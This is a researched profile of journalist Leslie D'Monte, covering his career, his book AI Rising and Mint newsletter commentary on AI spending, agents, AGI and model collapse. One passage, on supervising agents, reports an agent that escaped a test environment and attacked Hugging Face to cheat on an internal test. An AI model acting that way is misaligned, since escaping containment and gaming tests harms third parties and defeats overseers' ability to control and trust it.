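# Leslie D'Monte: career and writing on technology and AI

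## His posts, from crime reporting to Mint

Leslie D'Monte is an Indian journalist who writes about technology and science. From 2011 to 2019 he was national technology editor of Mint, an Indian business daily. He rejoined Mint's publisher in 2021 and stepped down from Mint in August 2025. He also wrote *AI Rising* (2023), a book about artificial intelligence and its uses in business and society.

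HT Media, the Delhi-based group that publishes the Hindustan Times, launched Mint in February 2007. According to *Changes at Mint* (2008), a report on the Indian media trade site exchange4media, the paper began as a joint venture with the Wall Street Journal. It was India's first business paper in the Berliner format, a page size between a tabloid and a broadsheet. Its first editor, Raju Narisetti, had spent 13 years at the Journal. By the end of 2008, Mint was available in five cities. Its website is Livemint.

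Much of D'Monte's later work concerns AI, and three terms recur in it. Generative AI produces text, images, code, audio or video in response to a request. AI agents, also called agentic AI, plan and carry out a series of actions for a user. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed test for it.

### Crime reporting and the computer press

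D'Monte started out as a crime reporter and filed stories on typewriters, according to the notes to *Three decades of tech journalism* (2025), his farewell episode of Mint Techcetra, the Mint technology podcast he co-hosted. It is unclear which paper he reported crime for, in which city, or for how long.

He then moved into the computer press. The same notes list Express Computer, an IT trade publication; Chip, a computer magazine; and ZDNet, a technology news site. They give no dates or job titles, so his role at each and the order in which he worked for them are unclear.

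The period of D'Monte's early work in technology is clearer than the jobs he held. In the notes, web browsers had just arrived, JavaScript, the programming language that makes web pages interactive, was going mainstream, and NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's trade association, was still establishing itself. A first email address cost ₹15,000. These memories fit the second half of the 1990s, since JavaScript first appeared in 1995, the year India also got its first public internet service.

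D'Monte's time as a crime reporter was short if two round figures for his career are roughly right. Counting back three decades of technology journalism from the farewell in August 2025 gives a start in about 1995. Jaico Books' *Leslie D'Monte*, the author note from his book's publisher, credits him with almost three decades in journalism of any kind. The note is undated but lists generative AI among his subjects, so it probably dates from around the time of the 2023 book. That would put his start in journalism in the mid-1990s too.

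exchange4media's *Leslie D'Monte rejoins TechCircle as Executive Editor* (2021) gives a second list of early employers, again without dates or titles: Business Standard, The Indian Express and The Times of India. The two lists may overlap. Express Computer belongs to a business publications division that The Indian Express' owner set up in 1990, according to The Indian Express' *Reimagining and Recreating the Future Using Technology*. "Indian Express" could therefore mean the daily newspaper, or it could mean the group and refer to his time at Express Computer. exchange4media was listing "top publications in the country", which sounds more like the newspaper, but this is weak evidence.

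That one mention is the only evidence that he worked at The Times of India. Nothing links his crime reporting to either of the two general dailies, though they are more likely places for it than a trade magazine for computer buyers.

### Business Standard

Business Standard, a national business daily, is the only early employer for which D'Monte's own articles provide dates. On 10 October 2006 he reported from Mumbai on Microsoft's Indian arm in *Live and kicking*. On 15 July 2008 he wrote about the same company again in *Coming of age*, which ends with a credit to Suveen K Sinha. exchange4media's list supports the reading that he was on the paper's staff, but neither article gives his job title or shows when he joined or left.

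Both articles are long company features, built from interviews with executives and analysts and a good deal of market data. In the 2006 article, D'Monte argued that Microsoft India was changing from a "lethargic" seller of boxed software into a more aggressive and more Indian company. As evidence, he noted that it now reported straight to headquarters in Redmond, whereas earlier it had been part of an Asia-Pacific zone. It had also brought out a cheap starter edition of Windows in Indian languages and was trying a scheme called Flexgo, which let people pay for a computer through prepaid cards while they used it. The company was targeting small firms too. India had eight million small and medium enterprises, he wrote, and only a quarter of them had a computer.

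Much of that article repeats what Microsoft's managers told D'Monte, and it ends with an optimistic forecast for the company's revenues. Its independent sources are mostly analysts, chiefly Alok Shende of the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. D'Monte tests the story more in a long sidebar, where he compares Microsoft's market shares with its rivals', product by product. Microsoft came third in business management software for mid-sized firms, behind SAP and Oracle.

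The 2008 feature is more sceptical. It opens by remarking that Microsoft "has seldom been good at making predictions", and says outright that the technology industry did not regard the company as much of an innovator. It also reports that Microsoft India was about to fold five business units into two, a reorganisation that had gone on "quietly, until the writing of this article". In an interview, the chairman, Ravi Venkatesan, said he aimed to reach Indians through computers, mobile phones and the internet, raise revenue to $1 billion, and improve the company's public image. Outside estimates put revenue at $850–900 million at the time.

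Two articles are a small sample, but they show D'Monte returning to a company after nearly two years and checking how its strategy had turned out. Journalists call this covering a beat, a subject area that a reporter follows regularly.

### The MIT fellowship, 2010–11

D'Monte spent the 2010–11 academic year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a Knight Science Journalism Fellow. MIT News' *12 journalists named Knight Fellows* (2009) describes the fellowship as a mid-career programme for working journalists who specialise in science, technology, medicine or the environment. Fellows get about nine months away from deadlines to read, find new sources and sit in on courses at MIT, Harvard and other nearby universities, without grades or credit. The fellowship does not lead to a degree and is not a research post. When D'Monte or his publisher calls him an MIT fellow, they mean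 this year of study.

The programme has few places. It took 12 journalists from seven countries the year before D'Monte and 12 from eight countries the year after. MIT News' *2011–12 Knight Science Journalism Fellows named* lists the later group's five selectors, who were the programme's director, Philip Hilts, along with a science writer, a health news editor, a film producer and an MIT professor of anthropology. D'Monte's selectors may have been different, but the fellowship is at least a sign that experienced science journalists thought well of his work.

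Jaico Books dates D'Monte's fellowship year to 2010–11, and Knight Science Journalism @MIT's *Class of 2011* lists him among 12 fellows, the only one with an address in India. Others came from Poland, Brazil, Zimbabwe, Germany and Britain.

The alumni page also lists him as "National Technology Editor" in Mumbai. If that was his title at Mint, it must be later than the job he held when MIT chose him, because he joined Mint only in November 2011, after the fellowship year had ended. His employer in 2010 is uncertain. Business Standard is the most likely candidate, but an article from July 2008 is too early to confirm it.

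One story from the farewell podcast may date from this year. According to the notes, D'Monte once walked into a basement lab in Boston to talk to a scientist who was building "a robotic exoskeleton for human brains". Boston is just across the river from MIT, but the story is undated, and he could have made the trip at another time as a technology reporter.

### Mint, 2011 to 2019

According to exchange4media, D'Monte was "Editor-South & National Technology Editor" at Mint from November 2011 to December 2019. At a little over eight years, this is his longest job for which both start and end dates are available. Mint was less than five years old when he joined.

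The title combines two jobs. A national technology editor decides which technology stories the paper should pursue across the country, assigns them to reporters, edits their copy and often writes as well. An editor for the south is responsible for the reporters in that region, whatever they cover, from company results to state politics. exchange4media did not report how D'Monte divided his time or how many people worked under him.

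Putting one editor in charge of both the south and technology makes sense for an Indian business paper, because much of the country's technology industry is in the southern cities of Bengaluru and Hyderabad. D'Monte had noted in his 2006 feature for Business Standard that Microsoft's development centre in Hyderabad was its largest outside Redmond.

It is unclear whether he held both titles for the full eight years, since people often take on a second responsibility later. The MIT alumni page lists him in Mumbai, which is an odd base for someone running southern coverage. He may have moved or done the regional job from a distance, or the page may list an old address.

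### Trivone and TechCircle

D'Monte left Mint in December 2019. There is no public account of what he did between then and November 2020, when he became publishing director of Trivone Digital Services, a digital media company. He stayed until August 2021. exchange4media describes this as "close to a year", but the dates it gives are about nine months apart.

Of the posts for which D'Monte's title is known, his publishing job at Trivone is the only one outside editing. A publisher usually runs the business side of a publication, including its budget, advertisers, events and decisions about new products. Only his title and dates at Trivone are public, so it is hard to say how closely his work followed that pattern.

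In August 2021 he returned to HT Media as executive editor of TechCircle, the group's title on technology and start-ups. D'Monte announced on social media on 4 August that he had rejoined "Mint (HT Media)" to run TechCircle, where he would work with the technology and start-up teams and put on events. The headline of exchange4media's item, which describes him as "rejoining" TechCircle, is misleading, because he had not worked there before, as far as the item shows.

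Jaico Books also says that D'Monte curates technology events and moderates panel discussions on new technologies and on policy. Such events can bring a specialist business title sponsors as well as readers, so his job at TechCircle probably included some of a publisher's work as well as an editor's.

His position over the next four years is unclear. In his announcement, D'Monte treated Mint and TechCircle almost as one employer, and his work later appeared under the Mint name, including on the Techcetra podcast. But exchange4media did not report that he got his old title back in 2021, and no dated record shows when he stopped being executive editor of TechCircle, if he did. He can safely be called national technology editor only for the years up to 2019.

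### Leaving Mint

On 8 August 2025, Mint's Techcetra podcast marked D'Monte's departure with an episode of about 31 minutes, a conversation looking back over his career. According to the episode notes, he was stepping down from both Mint and the podcast. Since the announcement came from Mint itself, there is little reason to doubt it, but the notes don't give his last working day, his reason for leaving or his final job title. They describe him only as the co-host who had been making AI and science easier to understand.

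D'Monte's work since then is known mainly from his own description. In August 2026 his profile on Substack, a newsletter platform, described him as a technology and science writer, the author of *AI Rising* and a speaker at TEDx, the local events that outside organisers run under licence from the TED conferences. He covers AI, "deeptech" (technology that grows out of scientific research) and digital policy, and he curates events and hosts podcasts. The profile lists no new employer.

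The same profile still lists him as host of "the Mint newsletter" a year after he left. This need not contradict the farewell, since a newsletter doesn't require a staff job and journalists often keep one going after they resign. The profile is undated, so he may also have written it before August 2025 and never updated it.

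## How his reporting moved towards AI

D'Monte was covering AI, as one subject among many, years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. His features on Microsoft for Business Standard were about the technology industry, covering what a company sold, who ran it and how it was doing against its rivals. At Mint he also wrote about new technologies themselves, including AI by 2016. He first argued at length about what AI would do to Indian business and society in his 2023 book.

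### AI at Mint before ChatGPT

DealStreetAsia, a news site that covers business deals in Asia, republished several of D'Monte's Mint stories. One is an early 2016 email interview with Jack Hidary, an American entrepreneur who was then a senior adviser at Google X, Google's lab for very ambitious projects, or "moonshots". Hidary was about to speak at EmTech India, a technology conference in New Delhi. A reprint on an energy-storage trade site, *Hidary, senior adviser at Google X Labs, on technology trends he sees* (2016), credits Mint but has no byline, so the attribution to D'Monte depends on DealStreetAsia, which lists the story under his name.

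Only one of the seven questions in the interview is about AI. The others cover internet trends, India's prospects as a "moonshot nation", solar power, Hidary's energy company and his work for two non-profit organisations. The interviewer, who had clearly been following the subject of AI, referred to Hidary's earlier remark that India needed more start-ups in AI and machine learning (software that learns patterns from data), and asked how the country should develop the skills.

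Hidary replied that India had plenty of technical talent but "has not yet focused on AI in a big way". He wanted the country to train far more engineers and scientists in AI, and then to support start-ups and incubators that specialised in it. He also expected AI systems to start helping people build the next generation of AI, as they now do. He warned that other countries were developing ever cheaper automation, and asked what India would do if millions of people lost manufacturing jobs to it.

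These are Hidary's arguments, not D'Monte's. An email interview gives the journalist little chance to push back, and none of the published questions challenges an answer. For example, Hidary predicted that the number of internet users would double from three billion to six billion within five years, but the International Telecommunication Union's estimates show that it took about nine years.

D'Monte also wrote about IBM's "cognitive" computing, which Fortune (2016) explained as the company's own term for applied AI and machine learning. IBM had a strong commercial reason to promote it, since revenue had fallen for 16 quarters in a row and its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, was presenting cognitive computing as the biggest bet in the company's 105-year history. In those years, a story about AI could easily appear under a company's brand name for it, so a search for "artificial intelligence"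 would probably miss some of D'Monte's early work on the subject.

Other stories had little or nothing to do with AI. D'Monte did an interview on the Internet of Things, the network of machines and household objects that collect data through sensors and send it over the internet. In 2019 he wrote about Libra, a digital currency that Facebook planned to launch. *With virtual money, Facebook bets on disrupting the world, again* (Lever and Charpentrat, 2019) dates the announcement to 18 June. Facebook had about two dozen partners and said it wanted to bring financial services to more than a billion people without bank accounts.

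D'Monte's story, which survives on DealStreetAsia as *Inside Facebook's plan to disrupt money with digital currency Libra*, opens with his own judgement that the odds were "stacked against" Facebook despite its enormous number of users. He was right. Regulators in several countries objected, the project changed its name to Diem, and its backers sold the assets in 2022 without launching a currency.

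His figures in the same paragraph are weaker. He wrote that Facebook, counting WhatsApp, had "nearly four billion users globally" and more than 700 million in India. Facebook was then reporting about 2.7 billion people across all its apps. He seems to have added Facebook's and WhatsApp's users together, which counts anyone with both apps twice.

DealStreetAsia also published a story by D'Monte on the use of technology against COVID-19. It can't be earlier than 2020, so he wrote it after his eight years as an editor at Mint, possibly in the months before he joined Trivone.

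DealStreetAsia's editors picked these few stories from his long career for readers interested in deals and start-ups, so the selection can't show what share of his work was about AI. In them, he moves between energy, digital money, connected devices and AI within a few years, as one would expect of a national technology editor.

### *AI Rising*

D'Monte wrote *AI Rising: India's Artificial Intelligence Growth Story* with Jayanth N. Kolla, the founder of the research and consulting firm Convergence Catalyst. Jaico Books published the 272-page paperback on 20 June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT was released. Kolla advises multinationals and start-ups on product plans and growth strategies for new technologies, so he had a commercial interest in the industry the book describes, though that doesn't make its claims wrong.

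The publisher addresses its description to students, entrepreneurs, policymakers, executives and investors, and promises them enough information to form their own opinion of AI. It opens with the claim that the "long, harsh winter is over", echoing "AI winter", researchers' term for periods when progress disappointed and funding dried up. The last one had ended well before 2023, as Hidary's optimism in 2016 suggests, but the phrase suited a year when the general public had just discovered chatbots.

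The book has four parts and 15 chapters:

- **Understanding AI** covers the history of the field and its basic ideas.
- **AI in India** is about companies, start-ups, data, digital payments, Indian languages and "super apps", which combine many services in one app.
- **Holistic AI** deals with bias, deepfakes (fake but realistic images, audio or video of real people), ethics and policy.
- **The future of AI** includes the metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds.

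Part one is explanation, and part two is mostly industry reporting, which D'Monte had done for years in newspapers. The argument about effects is mostly in the second half.

### The case for Indian AI

*Building AI the Indian Way* (Dileesh, 2025), written by a reader, is the fullest summary of the book's claims about India. In Dileesh's reading, India's AI will differ from other countries' because it has to work with patchy data, uneven infrastructure and many languages. China could build AI into apps that most of its people already used for everything, and Western companies had cloud computing and plenty of venture capital. India had a mixture of small start-ups and big corporations, with Reliance and Adani competing over infrastructure while Google and Meta worked on Indian languages.

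Most of the supporting examples are practical. A farmer in Andhra Pradesh checks an AI forecast before sowing. Algorithms screen for early signs of eye disease and analyse MRI scans. Lenders use software to judge small traders by how they pay their bills, since many have no useful credit score. In Indore, sanitation workers learn to operate a robot that cleans manholes. Cleaning sewers by hand is dangerous work that in India falls mainly to people from the lowest castes, and the robot's maker, Genrobotics, offers them a skilled job instead.

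Some of this stretches the meaning of AI. UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, lets Indians send money instantly between bank accounts by phone, often by scanning a QR code. It is one of India's great technical successes, but it is a payments system, not an AI system, although AI helps detect fraud on it. A book that includes payments, cryptocurrency and super apps in its account of AI's growth risks crediting AI with the achievements of digital technology in general.

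D'Monte and Kolla also discuss the risks of AI. Dileesh lists algorithms that score people unfairly, private firms that hoard personal data, and systems trained on data from city dwellers that fail in villages. D'Monte and Kolla wanted regulation to put citizens ahead of companies. In a passage that the book blogger Anuradha Sowmyanarayanan quotes, they call for laws on data security and on how AI applications use data. She adds that they wanted anyone introducing AI to take account of existing inequalities in Indian society.

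### Jobs, self-awareness and risk

The authors were fairly optimistic about jobs. According to Sowmyanarayanan, they expected demand for specialists in AI, process automation, information security, robotics and design, and for people in e-commerce, digital marketing and remote customer service. The list covers only growing occupations, not how many jobs AI would remove or whether the people who lost them could do the new ones.

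The publisher's description also raises the question of whether AI might "even become self-aware". According to Goodreads reviewer Auraofthoughts, the book says that a machine can be intelligent without having human-like intelligence, and that AI will make people's work easier and more precise without replacing the human brain. The first point is useful for beginners, since a program can do a task well whether or not it experiences anything, but it leaves open whether a machine could ever become self-aware.

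Padmajha, who reviews books on her blog, wrote that the book's scenarios of AI surpassing human abilities made her uneasy. Sowmyanarayanan quotes a warning against deciding too early that one understands AI, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. This may be one of the quotations that open the book's chapters, and it is not evidence that D'Monte and Kolla shared Yudkowsky's fears. Dileesh got the impression that they saw AI as a set of tools and not as a threat to human existence.

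### Reception

Ordinary readers and book bloggers wrote nearly all the available reviews, and most of them liked the book. On Goodreads, 30 of 36 ratings were four or five stars, and none were one star. Readers praised the plain language and the Indian examples, and several said they had known little about AI before reading it.

There are reasons to discount some of this praise. Sowmyanarayanan and Padmajha say they received free copies through Writer's Melon, which supplies books to Indian bloggers for review. Almost all the Goodreads reviews date from September and October 2023, months after publication, which looks like a publicity campaign. One mostly rewords the publisher's description. Four of the eight reviews on Desertcart, an online shop, repeat text from Goodreads.

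The book also had endorsements from Pranav Mistry, head of the technology company Two Platforms, and Sukumar Ranganathan, editor-in-chief of the Hindustan Times. Ranganathan had been the editor of Mint for much of D'Monte's time there, so he was hardly neutral.

Reviewers most often complained that the book lacked depth. Arun Philips, who posted the earliest Goodreads review in July 2023, called it a decent overview but said it "lacks detail on many of the topics". Two reviewers who liked the book also wanted more depth in places. Harish Namboothiri recommended it but found parts repetitive and compared its charts to something pasted from PowerPoint. A buyer on Desertcart was the harshest, saying it was like reading "a bunch of tabloid articles on AI".

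The tabloid comparison seems unfair, since the book has references and a section on policy, but the complaint about depth is convincing. The book has 15 chapters in 272 pages, or about 18 pages each, and one chapter has to cover every major Indian language. D'Monte had spent his career writing features that give busy readers the main points of a subject, and the book seems to have the strengths and limits of that form. It suits beginners better than investors or policymakers, although the publisher intended it for all three.

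### What has dated since 2023

Parts of the book dated quickly. The publisher's description presents Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing as the main challengers to ChatGPT, but Microsoft renamed its chatbot to Copilot in November 2023 and Google renamed Bard to Gemini in February 2024. The metaverse, which the book covers in its section on the future, lost much of its appeal as technology companies moved their money into generative AI. AI agents have become central to the industry, but none of the detailed reviews of the book mentions them.

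The call for a data law was out of date within two months. India's parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, though the government did not issue detailed rules until November 2025. Public spending has also grown. PIB's *Transforming India with AI* (2025), a document from the Indian government's press office, puts investment at over ₹10,300 crore (₹103 billion) and counts 38,000 graphics processing units, the chips that most AI systems run on. The government has good reason to advertise these figures, and they measure what it has committed rather than what anyone has achieved with it. Still, by these figures, India has changed a great deal since Hidary criticised it in 2016.

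Auraofthoughts also took from the book a confident forecast that India would lead the world in AI software. That hasn't happened so far, and the leading models come from American and Chinese companies.

The optimism about customer service now looks doubtful too. In July 2023, weeks after the book came out, Suumit Shah, founder of the Indian e-commerce company Dukaan, announced that he had replaced 90% of his support staff with a chatbot. Chatbots can plainly answer customers' questions, though one founder's announcement doesn't show what will happen to the whole occupation.

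The book also cites survey findings from Oxford and Yale, according to a Goodreads reviewer. These were probably from the survey of 352 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues released in 2017. The respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. When Grace's team put a similar question to a much larger group in late 2023, the estimate was 2047.

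In their acknowledgements, D'Monte and Kolla said that people had written every paragraph of the book and that it was "maybe one of the last ones of its kind on the subject".

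## The Tech Talk newsletter and his views on AI

Tech Talk is Mint's Friday newsletter on technology and AI. Mint publishes it free on Substack under the name Mint Tech & AI, along with Transformer, its Monday newsletter. The newsletter directory Reletter lists D'Monte as one of the publication's three writers, alongside fellow technology journalists Jas Bardia and Shouvik Das.

It is unclear when D'Monte began writing Tech Talk, but the Substack edition probably started while he was still at Mint. Reletter counted 68 issues about two weeks after India's AI summit of February 2026. If the newsletter came out twice a week, as advertised, the first issue would date from about July 2025, the month before he left Mint. But the three latest issues listed were spread over three weeks, and at one a week the first would date from late 2024.

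### What an issue contains

The late December issue, Mint's *Inside the AI frenzy* (2025), opens with an essay on whether spending on AI is paying off, followed by a guide to an AI tool and short news summaries. The summaries cover OpenAI's new protections for teenage users and a system to help doctors make decisions, which the Indian government wants in nearly 70,000 hospitals. They also include nine prompts for getting a personality reading from the chatbot Grok based on a date of birth.

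The tool guide is about mini-apps in Google's Gemini chatbot. A user describes an app, such as one that evaluates a product's features and drafts marketing ideas, and Gemini builds it inside the chat. The guide explains which setting to switch on and lists the benefits, but mentions no drawbacks. A note at the end says, without giving test results, that the recommendations are based on internal testing and that the toolmakers had no influence on them.

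Jaspreet Bindra and Anuj Magazine wrote the guide for AI&Beyond, a firm that teaches people to use AI. Bindra co-founded the firm and writes opinion columns for Mint. In *The Agentic Revolution of AI Has Already Sneaked into Human Life*, Bindra (2025) repeated an account by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in which AI moves from perception to generation and then to agents. The December essay divides the history of AI in much the same way. This scheme is convenient for beginners, but Huang's company sells the chips for each new stage.

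The issue lists Rashmi Sanyal as editor and Tushar Deep Singh as producer, but no author. The sign-off tells readers who reply that "I'll respond", which suggests a single writer. D'Monte is a plausible candidate, since his profile still lists him as host and Reletter listed him in March 2026. But both pages carry the same biographical note, which may predate his departure, and Bardia or Das could have taken over. It is unclear which issues, if any, D'Monte wrote after August 2025, so it is safer to attribute the essay's opinions to Mint.

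### The boom and the bubble

The December essay begins with the scale of AI spending. Nvidia had become the first company worth $5 trillion in late October, and about 89% of its revenue came from data centres. Gartner, a research firm, expected the world to spend nearly $1.5 trillion on AI in 2025. Nvidia, which has the most to gain if others believe its forecast, estimated that annual spending on AI infrastructure would reach $3–4 trillion by 2030.

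Mint then described what critics call circular investment. For example, Nvidia might invest in OpenAI, which would use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. The purchase would count as revenue for Nvidia, pushing up its share price and giving it more to invest. This can be a problem even if nobody is cheating, because sales look strong while part of the money comes from the seller. If OpenAI's customers don't eventually pay enough, Nvidia would lose both as an investor and as a supplier.

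The essay's main example was Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Mint dated the announcement to October, but the companies announced the plan on 22 September, as a letter of intent rather than a final contract. The essay also mentioned talks about Amazon investing more than $10 billion in OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a funding round with $30 billion from Nvidia and up to $50 billion from Amazon, which also sells OpenAI cloud computing. The critics' description therefore fitted at least as well as it had when the essay was published.

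Mint countered the fear of a bubble by quoting Huang, who said that customers were paying for AI services, and researchers at JP Morgan, the American bank. The researchers compared AI with the telecoms boom of the 1990s, when companies used only about 7% of the world's fibre-optic network at its peak. Data centres were running at close to 80% of capacity. That difference makes a glut of idle buildings unlikely in the short term, but it doesn't show whether the demand is profitable, because an AI company can fill a data centre with work that it sells at a loss. JP Morgan also has a financial interest in the boom, because it lends to data-centre builders.

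The essay ended its discussion of the bubble with JP Morgan's view that the risk of overbuilding "seems limited in the near term". Mint was a little gloomier. It warned, without citing anyone, that heavy spending could squeeze profit margins, delay returns and weaken demand, and that a change of mood among investors could bring down share prices.

One figure in the essay is plainly wrong. Mint wrote that OpenAI claimed "more than a million ChatGPT users". ChatGPT reached a million users five days after its release in 2022, and in October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users. The writer may have meant a billion, or may have been thinking of the million business customers OpenAI announced in November 2025. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, but an editor should have caught it in a newsletter about AI.

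### Are companies getting their money back?

The essay contrasted two studies of the returns on generative AI. In a study by the Wharton business school, about three-quarters of large American firms reported a positive return. In an MIT study, 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return, despite $30–40 billion of investment. The results conflict less than Mint's word "contradictions" suggests, because the researchers measured different things.

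Wharton surveyed about 800 senior decision-makers and asked how their companies' investments were performing. They had often chosen or approved the tools, so they had some reason to answer favourably. The question also covered ordinary uses such as drafting text and analysing data, where a company can see a benefit without rebuilding anything.

The MIT figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (July 2025), a report by the university's Project NANDA. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The 95% refers to AI systems built or adapted for a particular company's work. About 60% of organisations had looked into such a system, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use with a marked effect on productivity or profit.

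The 95% therefore includes the 40% of organisations that had never considered a tailored system. Among those that ran a pilot, about one in four succeeded. That is still a high failure rate, but trials of new business software often fail, and this figure probably would not have made headlines worldwide. The report counted general chatbots separately, and about 40% of organisations had deployed one. Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommended systems that remember and learn, so the project had an interest in finding that existing systems fell short.

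Two more of the essay's figures need care. In July 2024, Gartner predicted that companies would abandon 30% of generative AI projects after the trial stage by the end of 2025. By late December 2025 that deadline was days away, and a count of actual failures would have been more useful than a prediction. Greyhound Research, a consultancy, reported that 64% of Indian organisations had not scaled up even half of their AI pilots. That means about a third had scaled up half or more, which is a respectable result for experiments.

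Mint had stronger support when it cited the MIT report's explanation for weak returns. Individual employees saved time, but this did not improve the company's financial results because the tools fitted poorly into its existing work. The essay therefore advised companies to decide what problem they have before choosing between older AI, generative AI and agents, since "the technology should follow the problem". It warned that they otherwise risk "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates how much it uses AI or how much the AI achieves.

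### Can agents work without supervision?

Mint was sceptical about AI agents that write software. It acknowledged that they could produce and fix code in minutes, but said they invent facts, miss basic errors and sometimes break the systems they are supposed to improve. "Fully autonomous developers cannot yet be trusted," it concluded. This is the essay's strongest opinion, and the main evidence for it was a trial in which programmers who used AI took 19% longer.

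METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, ran the trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they already knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to be done either without AI or with any AI tool the developer chose, usually the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models. Because the assignment was random, a difference in the average time was probably due to the tools rather than to how hard the tasks were.

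The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster. It slowed them down, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. That gap is perhaps the trial's most useful finding, because it gives a reason to distrust surveys, such as Wharton's, in which people estimate their own productivity.

Mint's claim that AI "can slow teams down" went beyond METR's trial, which timed individual developers. The developers also knew large, mature code bases in detail, so an AI tool had less to contribute than it would have for a newcomer or on a new project. METR warned against applying the result to most developers. The essay did not mention these limits or that the tools in the trial were several generations old by December.

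In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR estimated that developers from its first trial were now about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster. Both estimates had wide margins of error that included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers by then refused to work without AI or held back tasks on which they wanted to use it. The earlier finding of a 19% slowdown is best read as a measurement of early 2025, and Mint relied on it too heavily.

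The case for supervising agents has also changed since the December essay, where the concern was incompetence. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an internal test. Some people dismissed the incident as a marketing stunt. If the account is right, the agent was quite good at its task but pursued it in a way nobody wanted. Human judgement matters in both cases, but checking code for mistakes will not contain an agent that can break out of its test environment.

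### AGI and the singularity

*Is AI on the cusp of a singularity?* (D'Monte, 2025) discusses Elon Musk's statement that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity". D'Monte's article appeared on 25 February 2025, shortly before he left Mint. Musk's company xAI had released its Grok 3 model about a week earlier, so Musk had a commercial interest in making grand claims about AI.

D'Monte started with the words "If Elon Musk is to be believed", which attributed the claim to Musk without endorsing or rejecting it. He then explained the metaphor. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which not even light can escape. Musk was implying that AI had reached, or almost reached, a point of no return.

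The article gave a standard definition of the singularity as the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence and sets off rapid, unpredictable technological growth. But D'Monte added that "it's known as artificial general intelligence", which conflates two ideas. AGI is a level of ability, and the singularity is a process that might follow from it. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. A machine that is better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same in turn.

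The difference matters when judging Musk's claim. An AI could match human researchers and still improve slowly if progress depended on scarce chips, electricity or experiments that take months. Someone who believes AGI is close can therefore reasonably doubt that a singularity will follow soon. A reader who learned from the article that AGI and the singularity are the same would miss one of the main disagreements in the field.

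In the December newsletter, D'Monte was more cautious about AGI. He wrote that agents were "nudging AI closer" to it, but gave no date. The claim is modest and fair, since an AI that can only answer questions clearly can't do much of what people do at work.

Musk made a bolder claim in July 2026, when he wrote that "we are in the Singularity". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said much the same on a podcast. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk cited AI systems that had hacked into outside systems and solved open problems in mathematics. It also reports that scientists think superintelligent AI could take decades and depends on breakthroughs that are still hypothetical.

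Musk had much better evidence in 2026 than when D'Monte wrote about him 17 months earlier, and such rapid change is a reason to be wary of estimates that a singularity is decades away. Still, solving a hard problem shows that an AI is capable, whereas showing that a singularity has begun would require evidence that AI is speeding up its own development and that each improvement makes the next come faster.

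### AI trained on AI-made text

In January 2026 the newsletter discussed a less dramatic risk. Kumari (2026) reposted the opening on TelecomLive, an Indian trade site, under the title *What should we do when AI starts believing its own fiction?*, and credited Mint's website without naming the writer. As with the December essay, it is unclear whether D'Monte wrote the piece.

The piece began with hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented facts confidently. According to the piece, even experts can fall for these when the subject lies outside their own field. It then turned to a deeper problem, which is that a model might repeat facts invented by an earlier one. Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, books and research papers, and some of that text now comes from other AI models.

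Researchers call an extreme version of this "model collapse." In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. Rare words and unusual facts disappeared first, because each model slightly overproduced what was common and the next was trained on that narrower sample. After several rounds, a model given a passage about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits.

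The result depends heavily on throwing away the original text. When Shumailov's team kept a tenth of it in each round, the models deteriorated much less. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, studied what happens when AI-made text is added to human text instead of replacing it. In their simple mathematical model, the error from repeated training grows without limit if each generation's data replaces the last. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds about 1.6 times (π²/6) its starting value, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the whole.

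The internet is more like the second case, since old books and articles do not disappear when a chatbot writes new ones. AI companies also filter their data and often train on AI-made text deliberately, such as solutions to mathematical problems that a computer can check. The concern in the newsletter about false facts is still reasonable, because an error that spreads across thousands of websites can look well supported to a person or a model, even if the model's overall performance does not decline.

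In another early 2026 issue, on "six ways AI is rewriting online rules", D'Monte looked at the same change from the reader's side. He wrote that until about a year earlier, people had shaped the internet by searching, writing blogs, editing Wikipedia and arguing on forums. If agents take over much of that, people could produce less new text, which would make the problem in the January issue harder to avoid.

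### India's AI policy

The December essay described the Indian government's effort to provide computing power without evaluating the policy. Mint wrote that the government, under the IndiaAI Mission, was "procuring 38,000 GPUs" and offering them to Indian companies at subsidised rates. "Procuring" is slightly misleading, because private data-centre companies own most of the chips. The government pools their capacity and pays part of the cost for start-ups and researchers.

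By the time of the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the government planned to add another 20,000 chips, according to Digital Watch's *India's AI Future Sovereign Infrastructure and Innovation at Scale*. Sunil Gupta, who runs the data-centre company Yotta, said there that the shortage of these chips was the main obstacle to India building its own AI. Yotta rents them out, so he would benefit if the government agreed with him.

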